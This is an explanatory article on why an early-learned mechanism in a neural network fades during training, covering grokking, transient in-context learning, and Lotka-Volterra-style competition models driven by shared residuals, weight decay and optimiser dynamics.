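# Why a fast-learned solution in a neural network fades: competition for shared resources

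## What it means for a learned mechanism to fade

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. The same network can often solve a task in more than one way. In several small networks that researchers have studied closely, one internal method, the fast mechanism, appears early in training and fits the examples well. A second method, the slow mechanism, fits the same examples but appears much later, and by the end of training it determines the network's behaviour.

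A difference in learning speed explains why the slow mechanism appears later, but not why the fast one declines. The fast mechanism still gives correct answers on the training examples, and training does not ordinarily undo something that works. Some link between the two mechanisms must account for the decline, and researchers disagree about what it is. To compare their explanations, it helps to know how a network turns inputs into answers, how training changes it, and how a decline could be measured.

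### Scores, losses and training steps

The networks in question choose among a fixed set of answers. For each input they compute one raw score per answer, the logit, and a function named softmax turns the logits $o_1, \dots, o_q$ into probabilities:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{o_j}}{\sum_k e^{o_k}}$$

An online textbook chapter, Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression*, works through an image classifier with logits of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog. Softmax gives them probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. Adding the same constant to every logit changes nothing, because only differences between logits matter. With two answers the whole calculation therefore depends on a single number, the lead $o_1 - o_2$ of one answer over the other:

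$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(o_1 - o_2)}}$$

Training usually measures how wrong the probabilities are with the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives the correct answer. If the picture shows a chicken, the loss is 0.37; if it shows a dog, it is 2.30. Gradient descent computes how the loss would change with each parameter, moves every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats. The derivative of the loss with respect to the logits is the predicted probability minus the target, which for the chicken picture is (0.21, −0.31, 0.10). A step of gradient descent therefore raises the chicken score and lowers each of the other two in proportion to the probability the network wrongly gives it. The part of the target that the network does not yet predict is called the residual, and it drives all further learning from that example.

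The residual shrinks as the network improves, but under cross-entropy it never reaches zero. As Dive into Deep Learning points out, the loss keeps falling after the answer is right, because raising the correct answer's score further above the others always lowers the loss slightly. The network therefore keeps changing after it reaches perfect training accuracy, and much of what follows happens in that late period.

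Weight decay pulls the other way. It adds to the loss a penalty on the squared norm of the parameters, as Dive into Deep Learning's *Weight Decay* defines it, where the norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. In the notation of Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, the total is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{x-ent}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

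with $\theta$ for the list of all parameters and $\alpha$ for the strength of the decay. Under plain gradient descent the penalty removes a fixed fraction of every parameter at every step. A parameter that the cross-entropy term stops pushing up will drift towards zero, so with decay switched on a mechanism needs a steady supply of residual just to stay where it is.

A mechanism here is what interpretability researchers call a circuit, which Varma and colleagues define as an internal process by which a network works, running all the way from inputs to logits. One network can contain several. Their simulation has two circuits, a generalising one $G$ and a memorising one $M$, and the network's logit for each answer is a weighted sum, $w_G o_G + w_M o_M$, so both contribute to the same output. This sum is an idealisation, because the simulated circuits are fixed lookup tables and training changes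 only how much each one contributes, whereas circuits in a real network take shape during training and may share parts.

### Two cases of fading

Grokking is the better known case. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers (the architecture behind large language models) on half of the table for an arithmetic operation and tested them on the other half. One operation was division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap round after 96, and the network saw each number only as an arbitrary symbol. Accuracy on the training half was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the held-out half barely moved before step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to catch up. The natural reading is that the network first memorised its half of the table and much later found a rule that covers all of it.

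Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, identified such a rule inside a one-layer transformer. They trained it on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the possible pairs. The finished network maps numbers to positions on a circle and adds them as rotations. They divided training into three phases: memorisation, up to about epoch 1,400 (an epoch is one pass through the training data); formation of the rotation circuit, up to epoch 9,400; and "cleanup", up to epoch 14,000, when the memorising components disappear. Test accuracy jumps during cleanup, well after the circuit has formed.

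The two experiments differ on weight decay, which matters for the coupling. Power and colleagues' million-step run had none, while Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without it or some other form of regularisation, meaning pressure towards simpler or smaller solutions. Later work has not fully resolved this difference. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) takes weight decay to be the main driver of delayed generalisation in modular addition but adds that the precise dynamics remain unclear. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) suggests that the term "grokking" may cover several distinct processes. It reproduces a late, abrupt closing of the gap between training and test error in a linear network that cannot memorise its sample. Only grokking that involves a memorising mechanism is relevant to fading, because that is the mechanism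 that fades.

In the second case, the change goes the other way, from a flexible method to a stored one. In-context learning (ICL) means answering from examples in the input, with no change to the parameters. In-weights learning (IWL) means answering from associations that training has stored in the parameters. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses a task that allows both. The network receives eight images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a ninth image to label. Three of the eight show the same character as the ninth, so the network can find a match and copy its label. Each character also keeps the same label throughout training, so the network can instead memorise the pairing and ignore the eight examples. The ability to use the examples rose, peaked and then slowly declined, while in-weights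 accuracy rose slowly and the training loss kept falling. Earlier experiments with the same settings missed the decline because they stopped at 500,000 steps, before the peak.

The same group later found that the mechanism replacing ICL can be a hybrid rather than pure recall. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) studies a smaller network with two attention layers and two labelled examples per input. The late mechanism in this network, which the paper calls context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL), recalls the label from the parameters but works only if that label appears somewhere in the input. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) reports the same early rise and slow decay of ICL in a different classification task, so the effect does not depend on handwritten characters.

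Singh and colleagues remarked in 2023 that transient ICL is, in a sense, the opposite of grokking. In grokking, the narrow solution fades and the general one stays, whereas in transient ICL the more generally useful solution fades. An account of the coupling that assumes training favours general solutions would therefore get transient ICL wrong.

### Outgrown or suppressed

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and the fast mechanism contributes a lead of 4 for A. Alone, it gives A a probability of $1/(1+e^{-4})$, or 98%. Later a slow mechanism develops and, on this input, contributes a lead of 8 for B. The two contributions add to a net lead of 4 for B, and the probability of A falls to 1.8%.

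Judged by the network's output, the fast mechanism has almost vanished, but the mechanism itself is unchanged. On an input where the slow mechanism favours neither answer, A is back at 98%. A fast mechanism in this condition is outgrown, meaning that it keeps its strength but something stronger outweighs it. If its own lead has instead shrunk from 4 to 0.5, the fast mechanism is suppressed, and A gets only 62% on the same input.

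The trouble is that an input on which the mechanisms disagree registers only the difference between their leads. A fast lead of 4 against a slow lead of 8 gives the same probabilities as 0.5 against 4.5:

| Fast lead for A | Slow lead for B | Probability of A, both active | Probability of A, slow one silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 98% | 98% |
| 4 | 8 | 1.8% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 1.8% | 62% |
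| 0.5 | 8 | 0.06% | 62% |

Following the disagreement over the course of training does not help either, because each measurement gives only the difference between two unknown strengths. A curve that falls from 98% to 1.8% is equally consistent with a slow mechanism growing past an unchanged fast one and with a fast mechanism collapsing while a modest slow one takes over. Even the further drop to 0.06% in the last row could come from a slow lead of 11.5 against a fast lead still at 4.

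This affects how to interpret the experiments, because some of the most striking curves come from disagreement tests. The "Flip" test that Singh and colleagues used in 2025 swaps the labels of the two examples in the input, so that ICL gives one answer and CIWL the other. It clearly shows which mechanism dominates at each point in training, as intended, but a falling Flip curve doesn't show whether ICL has lost strength. Held-out accuracy in grokking has a similar weakness if the memorising mechanism gives confident wrong answers on unseen inputs, as it does by construction in Varma and colleagues' simulation.

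Telling the two conditions apart requires a test whose result depends only on the fast mechanism. For ICL, both groups of experiments replace the labels in the input with 0 and 1, which training never attached to those characters. A network that relies on recall may still favour the old label, but the 2023 version scores only the choice between 0 and 1, so recall alone does no better than chance, which is 50%. For grokking, Nanda and colleagues remove the contribution of the slow mechanism, a rotation circuit that writes to the logits at a handful of frequencies. They delete those frequencies and compute the loss on the training data from what remains, which they call excluded loss. Restricted loss is computed the opposite way, by keeping those frequencies and deleting nearly everything else. The remaining option is to inspect the mechanism directly, without using the network's output, by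 tracking the size of the weights that implement it or the input positions to which an attention head attends.

Accuracy is an insensitive measure of fading, even on a well-designed test. The 62% above is a probability, and a network that outputs its highest-scoring answer still picks A with a lead of 0.5, just as it did with a lead of 4. Accuracy drops only when the lead becomes small compared with its variation from input to input. If leads are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the network answers about 69% of inputs correctly when the mean lead is 0.5 and nearly all of them when it is 4. A fall in accuracy while the slow mechanism is silent is therefore decent evidence of suppression, but steady accuracy doesn't rule out considerable weakening, which the loss would reveal.

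### Why speed is not enough

Outgrowing needs no interaction between the mechanisms. Suppression does, and a short argument shows why. Let $f$ be the strength of the fast mechanism, and suppose that its rate of change depends on $f$ alone:

$$\frac{df}{dt} = g(f)$$

The mechanism's strength $f$ starts near zero and grows. To decline later, it would have to pass back through a value it had already passed on the way up, and $g$ would have to be positive there the first time and negative the second. This is impossible because $g$ has only one value at each strength, so $f$ can rise and level off but never decline. The same holds for the slow mechanism, so if the two are uncoupled, one can overtake the other but neither can fade.

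The argument assumes that the training data and settings stay constant and that one number describes each mechanism. A mechanism with several changing parts might overshoot and then decline slightly on its own. So might one trained by an optimiser with momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. But neither effect would link the decline to a competitor's growth. If the fast mechanism loses most of its strength just as the slow one gains strength, the growth of one must be affecting the growth of the other, an influence called coupling.

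Accounts based only on learning speed don't explain why the fast-learned solution later fades. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) measured how long transformers of different sizes take to memorise random labels and how long they take to generalise on modular division. Small models generalised first and showed no delay. Larger models memorised faster, and the size at which the two times cross correlates consistently with the size at which grokking begins, though with a systematic offset. This explains well which mechanism comes first, but the memorisation times come from separate runs in which there was nothing to generalise, and Song and Ye explicitly leave interference between the two processes to future work.

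Coupling alone is not sufficient either, because it can also protect the mechanism that leads early. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes subcircuits that compete through a gate, a component that controls which of them the network uses. If the gate learns faster than the subcircuits, it favours whichever has a small early advantage, even if another would eventually have predicted better. To explain fading, coupling must weaken the fast mechanism and also let a slower one take over.

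Most proposals treat the coupling as competition for something limited. There are four main candidates:

- Both mechanisms add to the same logits, so any residual that one of them removes is no longer available to drive the other.
- Weight decay charges every mechanism for its parameter norm, which favours whichever one produces larger logits for the same norm, the property that Varma and colleagues call efficiency.
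- The mechanisms may need the same attention heads or the same internal dimensions for incompatible jobs, as Singh and colleagues found in the first layer of their 2025 network.
- Training may trade how well a solution fits the data against how complex it is, so that the preferred solution changes as the balance between the two shifts.

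## Lotka–Volterra models of two competing mechanisms

Since the 1920s, ecologists have described species that live off the same food with one short set of equations. In the notation of Niiyama, Furuhata and colleagues (2019), in *Lotka-Volterra Competition Mechanism Embedded in a Decision-Making Method*, the competitive Lotka–Volterra equations are

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = z_i\Big(a_i - \sum_j c_{ij}\, z_j\Big)$$

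where $z_i$ is the population of species $i$, $a_i$ is the rate at which it would grow in an empty environment, and $c_{ij}$ is how much each member of species $j$ slows that growth. The term $c_{ii}$ covers crowding by the species' own members. (The better known predator–prey equations use similar terms with different signs.)

Because $z_i$ multiplies the whole bracket, a population grows in proportion to its size, and a species that starts at zero stays there. The bracket also depends on every other species, so a population can rise and later fall even if nothing about the species itself changes. A mechanism described by a single number can rise and then fall in this way only if it is coupled to others.

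Niiyama and colleagues apply the equations to a gambler who chooses among slot machines with different average payouts. Their rule shifts the probability $P_i$ of choosing machine $i$ towards machines that pay well, and on average it gives

$$\frac{dP_i}{dt} = P_i\Big(\mu_i - \sum_j \mu_j P_j\Big)$$

where $\mu_i$ is the average payout of machine $i$ and the sum is what the gambler currently earns per play. One of their examples has four machines that pay 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. With equal probabilities at the start, the gambler earns 0.45, so the second machine pays more than the average and its share grows. Once the best machine has pushed earnings above 0.5, the same payout is below average and the second machine's share shrinks. Niiyama and colleagues prove that the best machine's share always tends to one.

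In this example, the limited resource is probability, because the shares must add up to one. The strengths of two mechanisms in a network don't have to add up to a fixed total, so any limit on them must come from the training equations.

### A training version (own derivation)

Consider a network with a single number as its output and a target of 1. The fast mechanism contributes $w_F$ and the slow one $w_S$, so the residual is $R = 1 - w_F - w_S$. Let each mechanism be a product of two trainable weights and a fixed gain, $w = s\,u\,v$. This is a crude picture of two layers in series, where a signal gets through only if both weights are non-zero. The gain $s$ says how much output the mechanism produces from weights of a given size, so it plays the role of efficiency. With squared loss and weight decay of strength $\alpha$, training minimises

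$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - w_F - w_S)^2 + \tfrac{\alpha}{2}\sum_{i}(u_i^2 + v_i^2)$$

Gradient descent with very small steps, known as gradient flow, changes the two weights of each mechanism at the rates

$$\frac{du}{dt} = s\,v\,R - \alpha u, \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = s\,u\,R - \alpha v$$

and the product rule then gives the rate for the mechanism as a whole:

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = s^2(u^2 + v^2)\,R - 2\alpha w$$

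If the two weights are equal, $u^2 + v^2 = 2uv = 2w/s$, and the equation becomes $dw/dt = 2s\,w\,(R - \alpha/s)$. Writing $k = 2s$ and $m = \alpha/s$ gives

$$\frac{dw_i}{dt} = k_i\, w_i\,(R - m_i)$$

Here $k_i$ is the speed of mechanism $i$, and $m_i$ is the residual it needs to maintain its strength. Substituting for $R$ turns the bracket into $1 - m_i - w_F - w_S$, so these are competitive Lotka–Volterra equations in which each mechanism competes with the other exactly as strongly as it competes with itself.

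The assumption of equal weights has some justification. *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* (2023) proves that, without decay, $u^2 - v^2$ never changes in a network built from such products, so weights that start equal stay equal. With decay, the equations above imply that this difference shrinks as $e^{-2\alpha t}$, so unequal weights gradually become balanced. Until then, the model can behave quite differently from the equal-weight case, which matters for real networks.

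Berthier (2022), in *Incremental Learning in Diagonal Linear Networks*, wrote each coefficient of a linear regression as $u^2/4$ and showed that gradient flow on $u$ obeys Lotka–Volterra equations. Each feature's correlation with the target acts as its growth rate, and the overlap between two features acts as their interaction. If features do not overlap, their coefficients follow separate logistic curves. Berthier's main theorem describes the order in which coefficients switch on, but it assumes that the features are anti-correlated, which makes every interaction cooperative. Under that assumption coefficients only rise, so the theorem does not cover redundant features, where one might displace another.

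### Speed sets the timetable and upkeep picks the winner

Dividing each training equation by $k_i w_i$ leaves $R - m_i$ on the right. Subtracting the slow mechanism's equation from the fast one's then removes the residual altogether (own derivation):

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(\frac{\ln w_F}{k_F} - \frac{\ln w_S}{k_S}\right) = m_S - m_F$$

If there is no upkeep term, the right-hand side is zero, so the quantity in brackets is constant and $w_S$ is always proportional to $w_F^{k_S/k_F}$. If one mechanism rises, so does the other, and neither can fade. The result is the same if the two upkeep terms are equal.

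If the fast mechanism takes more resources to maintain, the quantity in brackets falls indefinitely at a constant rate. The slow mechanism's strength has an upper limit, so the fall must eventually come from $\ln w_F$, which means the fast mechanism's strength decays exponentially. A head start or a higher speed delays this decay but does not prevent it.

The argument doesn't use the formula for $R$, so it also covers cross-entropy, as long as both mechanisms share the same residual. It does assume that training steps are very small and that both mechanisms fit the training data completely. If the fast mechanism only approximates the target while the slow one matches it exactly, squared loss alone eventually removes the fast one, because whatever it still contributes is an error. So "no fading without upkeep" applies only to two equally good solutions, which is the case where fading is puzzling.

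### A worked example

Let the fast mechanism have speed 1 and upkeep cost 0.2, and the slow one speed 0.2 and upkeep cost 0.05. Both start at a strength of 0.001. Solving the equations gives the following course (own derivation, rounded):

| Time | Fast mechanism | Slow mechanism | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.005 | 0.37 |
| 15 | 0.79 | 0.006 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 0.78 | 0.017 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.73 | 0.075 | 0.20 |
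| 140 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| 160 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| 180 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.15 |
| 200 | 0.04 | 0.86 | 0.10 |
| 250 | below 0.0001 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The fast mechanism grows first and is close to 0.8 by time 15. It stops there because it has cut the residual to 0.2, the level at which its growth only offsets its decay. The slow mechanism needs a residual of only 0.05 to offset its own decay, so it has a surplus of 0.15 and grows by 3% per unit of time, doubling about every 23 units. For a long while this makes almost no difference to the output. But each gain by the slow mechanism pushes the residual slightly below 0.2, and the fast mechanism can no longer offset its decay. The slow mechanism overtakes it soon after time 160. At the end, the residual is 0.05 and the fast mechanism is shrinking by about 15% per unit of time.

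On a plot, the fast mechanism would seem stable for 100 time units and then collapse over the next 100. The slow mechanism has been growing at nearly the same percentage rate since time 15, so no new event at time 100 causes the collapse. Halving the decay on both mechanisms halves the surplus that drives the slow one's growth, which roughly doubles the time it needs to take over.

Without upkeep costs, competition for a shared residual preserves the mechanism that learns first instead of making it fade. The fast mechanism grows about a thousandfold, to 0.996, and the residual goes to zero. The slow one grows by the fifth root of that factor, about fourfold, and stops near 0.004 because no residual is left to train it, although it would have fitted the data just as well. *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (2025) describes this effect in linear networks with parallel pathways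 as a "neural race", in which a pathway that finishes learning before another begins will fit all of the data by itself. In *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023), blocking one of two pathways for the first 150 epochs left the other with all the features.

If we instead remove the coupling by giving each mechanism its own residual $1 - w_i$, the fast mechanism settles at 0.8 and the slow one at 0.95. The fast mechanism is overtaken but persists. The slow one also grows much sooner, passing 0.8 at about time 45. Sharing a residual therefore delays the slow mechanism by more than a hundred time units and then eliminates the fast one.

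### Partial overlap and the exclusion condition

Real mechanisms may share only part of what they fit. Let the residual that drives mechanism $i$ be $1 - w_i - c\,w_j$, where the overlap $c$ is 0 for mechanisms that fit unrelated parts of the target and 1 for mechanisms whose contributions have the same pattern across all training examples. With $c = 0.5$ and the same upkeep costs as before, the strengths stop changing when

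$$w_F + 0.5\,w_S = 0.8, \qquad 0.5\,w_F + w_S = 0.95$$

which gives 0.43 for the fast mechanism and 0.73 for the slow one. They coexist, although the fast one has lost nearly half the strength it would have alone.

To find when it loses everything, suppose that the slow mechanism has settled by itself at $1 - m_S$. A small amount of the fast mechanism then faces a residual of $1 - c(1 - m_S)$, and it can grow only if this exceeds $m_F$. Competitive exclusion of the fast mechanism therefore requires (own derivation)

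$$c \;\ge\; \frac{1 - m_F}{1 - m_S}$$

or about 0.84 in the example. The speeds do not appear in the condition. At full overlap, any difference in upkeep is enough, however small, though a small difference means a very long wait. And full overlap is what the puzzle calls for: two mechanisms that each reproduce the target on every training example necessarily have the same pattern on those examples, however differently they behave elsewhere.

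An overlap above 1 would mean each mechanism inhibits the other more than itself. *Maximally chaotic competition for attention in the cultural domain* (2026) models identical items competing for attention. The system converges on coexistence when self-interaction is stronger than competition, and on a single winner when competition is stronger. In the example here, the fast mechanism would permanently exclude the slow one if $c$ exceeded about 1.19. Squared loss alone cannot produce this, because the overlap between two contributions of equal size is at most 1. Competition for shared components could, and Singh and colleagues wrote such a term directly into their 2025 toy model.

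### Why the preferred mechanism comes late

For the two-weight product, $k = 2s$ and $m = \alpha/s$, so speed times upkeep equals $2\alpha$ for every mechanism in the network. A larger gain makes a mechanism faster and also lowers its upkeep, so the derivation does not allow a fast mechanism with high upkeep alongside a slow one with low upkeep when both have the same decay. The worked example breaks this rule (1 × 0.2 is not 0.2 × 0.05). It is a valid competition model, but two-weight products under uniform decay cannot produce its constants.

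Under the rule, with $\alpha = 0.1$, a gain of 0.5 gives the fast mechanism its speed of 1 and upkeep of 0.2. For the supposedly slow mechanism, an upkeep of 0.05 requires a gain of 2, which gives it a speed of 4. It would therefore learn four times as quickly from the same residual, and could emerge later only if it started much weaker. For the two strengths to cross at time 50, the slow mechanism would need an initial strength of around $10^{-24}$ (own derivation), which is hard to get from ordinary random weights.

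Extra stages are a more natural explanation. *Optimization Insights into Deep Diagonal Linear Networks* (2024) gives the training equations for a product of $L$ weights, where each weight changes in proportion to the product of all the others. If the weights are equal, adding the gain and the decay gives (own derivation)

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = L\left(s^{2/L}\, w^{\,2 - 2/L}\, R - \alpha w\right)$$

With $L = 2$, this is the earlier equation. With $L = 3$, growth relative to current strength scales with the cube root of $w$, so the mechanism grows slowly at first, even if its gain is large, and accelerates as it gets stronger. A solution that needs several parts in place before any of them is useful would behave this way.

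Extra stages also create a threshold. A three-weight mechanism grows only while $w$ exceeds $(\alpha/R)^3/s^2$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and a gain of 2, the threshold is 0.00025 at the start of training, when the residual is 1, and about 0.03 after the fast mechanism has cut the residual to 0.2. A slow mechanism that has reached only 0.01 by then will shrink to zero. At full strength, the same mechanism would need a residual of just 0.06 and would easily outcompete the fast one. The early solution can therefore keep out a better one indefinitely, and whether it fades depends on how much the slow mechanism has grown before the residual becomes small.

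### When the optimiser supplies the coupling

Two recent models link the mechanisms through how the optimiser takes its steps, rather than through the loss and the decay as in the models described so far.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, started from an observation about two unrelated tasks. They trained one network on both, with the second task ten times rarer than the first. It might be expected to take ten times as long to learn, but it took only about twice as long, and its rapid progress began when the first task was finished. They call this the Domino effect. Their explanation involves optimisers that use the sign of each entry in the gradient and ignore its size, or come close to doing so. While the common task has by far the larger gradient, it determines nearly every sign, and the rare task has almost no influence on the step. In their Resource model,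 the unlearned part $u_i$ of skill $i$ shrinks at the rate

$$\frac{du_i}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{p_i u_i}{\sum_j p_j u_j + N_0}$$

where $p_i$ is how often the skill comes up, $\eta$ sets the overall pace and $N_0$ stands for wasted effort. Each skill gets a share of a fixed budget in proportion to its gradient.

The same method of dividing and subtracting works here too. As Liu and colleagues point out, $u_i^{1/p_i}$ takes the same value for every skill throughout training, so all the skills advance together and none goes backwards. Competition for the optimiser's updates delays a skill but does not make an established one decline. Skills declined only when Liu and colleagues trained more of them than the model had dimensions, so that progress on some directly undid others, and some ended up worse than random guessing. The model is also limited as an account of fading because its skills are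 separate tasks, each with its own target, rather than two solutions to one task.

The large-step case is more relevant to why a fast-learned solution fades. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks* (Kim and Lee, 2026) studies parallel pathways whose outputs add up to a single target, with no weight decay. With small steps, the pathway with a slight initial advantage ends up carrying the whole signal while the others stay near zero. If the pathways differ in depth, the shallower one learns faster and carries the signal, which fits the idea that mechanisms with extra stages are learned later.

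With large steps, the leader takes over as before but then loses part of its strength because the solution it reaches is too sharp. Sharpness is the steepest curvature of the loss around a solution. Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ cannot settle where the sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$, because each step overshoots by more than the last. A solution that relies on one deep pathway is sharp, and spreading the signal evenly over $H$ pathways of depth $L$ multiplies the sharpness by $H^{2/L - 1}$. For two pathways of depth 20, which Kim and Lee simulate, the sharpness falls to about 54% of its one-pathway value. The overshooting steps move signal from the dominant pathway to the weaker one until the sharpness is back at $2/\eta$. Kim and Lee saw the same shift in a small nonlinear network.

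This is an exception to the rule that nothing fades without upkeep, because the rule assumes very small steps. It does not lead to exclusion, because pathways of equal depth move towards an even split, so the early leader loses at most half of the signal. The effect disappears for products of two weights, where the formula gives a factor of exactly 1.

### Testing the analogy on modular addition

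In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) come closest to studying these equations in real networks. They trained small networks on addition modulo 59 and treated the possible solutions as species. Each input number has an embedding, a list of 128 trainable values, which feeds into a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. As in Nanda and colleagues' transformer, the trained network places the numbers on circles. There are 29 possible circles, one for each frequency at which the numbers can wind round. A random embedding contains some of every frequency, but under a strong weight decay of 0.5, usually only three to five survive training and the rest shrink to almost nothing.

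Ding and colleagues measured each frequency's signal, the squared size of its component in the embedding. They took ten initial embeddings and trained each one 50 times with different starting weights in the rest of the network and different splits of the data. The correlation between a frequency's initial signal and how often it survived was 0.85. To test whether the signal caused survival, they increased or decreased a single frequency's signal before training. The frequency survived nearly every time when its signal was far above the others, and rarely when it was far below. How fast a frequency grew in the first few steps also mattered.

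They then varied the number of embedding dimensions, which they regard as the resources, from 16 to 128, and found that more frequencies survived in larger embeddings. This fits the idea that frequencies compete for room, but larger embeddings may instead leave more survivors because they offer better starting material, with no change in the competition. When the researchers froze the random embedding and trained only the later layers, test loss improved sharply once the embedding had more than 59 dimensions, because a random embedding of that size already contains a perfect circle for every frequency.

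Varying the weight decay gives stronger evidence. With no decay, all the frequencies survived and the network failed to generalise. As the decay increased from zero, the number of surviving frequencies gradually fell. The competition equations predict this, since in them nothing fades without weight decay.

No frequency is inherently faster to learn or easier to maintain than another, because 59 is prime and relabelling the numbers can turn any frequency into any other. In the two-weight model, mechanisms that are equally fast and equally easy to maintain keep their initial ratio, and none excludes another. Competition between frequencies, in which the strongest at the start wins, looks more like the threshold model, where decay removes whatever was too weak when the residual ran low. In a fast–slow pair, by contrast, the mechanism with the early lead disappears.

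Ding and colleagues also fitted equations to the signals. A Lotka–Volterra form with products of signals matched the measured growth rates almost perfectly, but it had too many free coefficients (29 frequencies give 435 different products), and the errors quickly accumulated when the researchers used it to compute a whole trajectory. A linear equation worked better:

$$\frac{d\mathbf{x}}{dt} = \mathbf{A}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}$$

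where $\mathbf{x}$ lists the signals and each entry of $\mathbf{A}$ gives the influence of one frequency on another. It reproduced the trajectories well, even with most of the entries forced to zero.

In a linear equation, the effect of one frequency on another does not depend on how strong the second one is, so a frequency at zero can come back, whereas an extinct species in a Lotka–Volterra system cannot. When the researchers erased all but the strongest frequency before training, the network revived several of the others and ended up with four. Linear competition for a shared residual also does not lead to exclusion. If $dw_i/dt = g_i R - h_i w_i$, with positive constants $g_i$ and $h_i$, each mechanism settles at $g_i R/h_i$, which a competitor can make small but not zero (own derivation).

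The two-weight model produces a linear equation when its weights start far from balance. If $v$ is much larger than $u$ and hardly moves, the growth term $s^2(u^2 + v^2)R$ is close to $s^2 v^2 R$, which no longer depends on $w$. Ding and colleagues give a similar explanation, that networks should follow linear equations if they are wide enough for theory to treat their training as linear. The multiplicative growth that exclusion depends on may therefore describe training poorly early on and better after decay has brought the weights into balance.

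Their fit cannot settle this because it uses only the first 1,000 steps. The gradient on the embedding peaks at around step 100 and is close to zero by step 1,000, after which weight decay drives nearly all the change. They stopped there to study how the frequencies influence one another without fitting the decay. The good linear fit therefore gives little evidence about the later period, when upkeep matters most.

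The frequencies also help each other as much as they compete. In the trained networks, a single frequency could not do the addition, two still left a considerable loss, and three brought it close to zero. The fitted influences include both helpful and harmful pairs. The study supports a role for weight decay in determining how many solutions survive. It does not test the replacement of a fast mechanism by a slow one, because no frequency solves the task early and then gives way to a slower one.

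### A race inside each neuron

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, also describe frequencies as competing, but their equations show a different process. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons on addition modulo 23. Each neuron starts with a mixture of all 11 frequencies and ends up with one. The winner depends on how large each frequency is at the start and on how well its phase in the neuron's input weights matches its phase in the output weights. With $a$ and $b$ for the sizes of a frequency in the input and output weights, $D$ for the mismatch between the phases and $p$ for the modulus, early training follows approximately

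$$\frac{da}{dt} = 2p\,a\,b\cos D, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = p\,a^2\cos D$$

while $D$ itself shrinks towards zero. No other frequency appears in these equations, and He and colleagues state plainly that they are fully decoupled. One frequency comes to dominate because growth feeds on itself, so a small initial advantage soon becomes overwhelming. This makes it a race, in which the losers are outgrown and not suppressed.

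The decoupling arises because the derivation assumes that the weights are still so small that the network gives every answer nearly the same probability, which leaves almost the whole residual available to every frequency. The competition equations behave the same way at the start, when $R$ is close to 1 and each mechanism grows as if it were alone. Coupling through the residual begins only when the predictions improve, so evidence from this stage cannot count against it.

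Suppression comes later, in a run where He and colleagues held out a quarter of the data and applied a weight decay of 2. The network first memorised its training examples. Then weight decay removed the weaker frequencies in each neuron while the loss was still pushing the dominant one up, and test loss fell steeply. From about step 10,000, the residual was so small that weight decay dominated, the parameter norm shrank, and the remaining test errors slowly disappeared. This order matches the competition model, in which components grow while the residual is plentiful and the weaker ones shrink once it is scarce.

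He and colleagues, however, describe the memorising network as a perturbed version of the final Fourier solution, with the dominant frequencies already emerging and noise in the others. In this account, what fades is not a separate memorising mechanism. If this is right, the fast and slow solutions are largely made of the same weights, so two strengths $w_F$ and $w_S$ are a questionable summary of grokking in this network.

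## First view: the shared output supplies the competition

Two mechanisms that add to the same logits share a residual, so they are coupled even if they have no weights, attention heads or internal dimensions in common. This explanation of fading makes the fewest assumptions, because it relies only on the cross-entropy loss. It also predicts that the fast mechanism loses the gradient that sustains it just as the slow one becomes strong.

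But losing support is different from being pushed down, and the gradient shows how far apart the two are.

### The push on a mechanism's strength

Let the fast mechanism contribute $a\,o_j$ to the logit of answer $j$, where the pattern $o_j$ is fixed for each input and training adjusts only the strength $a$. Everything else in the network, including the slow mechanism, adds its own amount to each logit. Since the gradient on the logits is the predicted probability minus the target, the chain rule gives the push on $a$ from an example whose correct answer is $y$:

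$$-\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a} = o_y - \sum_j p_j\, o_j$$

This is the mechanism's logit for the right answer minus its average logit over all the answers, weighted by the network's probabilities. The slow mechanism affects the push only through those probabilities. As $p_y$ approaches 1, the average approaches $o_y$ and the push approaches zero. With two answers, the expression reduces to $(1 - p_y)\,m$, where $1 - p_y$ is the residual and $m$ is the mechanism's margin, its logit for the right answer minus its logit for the wrong one.

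Suppose that the fast mechanism ranks the right answer first. Then $o_y$ is the largest of its logits, and no weighted average of them can exceed it, so the push is zero or positive whatever the slow mechanism does. If this holds for every training example, the output can never reduce $a$ (own derivation). For example, a fast mechanism with a margin of 1 and a strength of 4 leaves a residual of 1.8% on its own. A slow mechanism that adds a lead of 8 for the same answer cuts the residual, and with it the push, by a factor of about 2,900. The fast mechanism then practically stops growing, but its strength does not fall.

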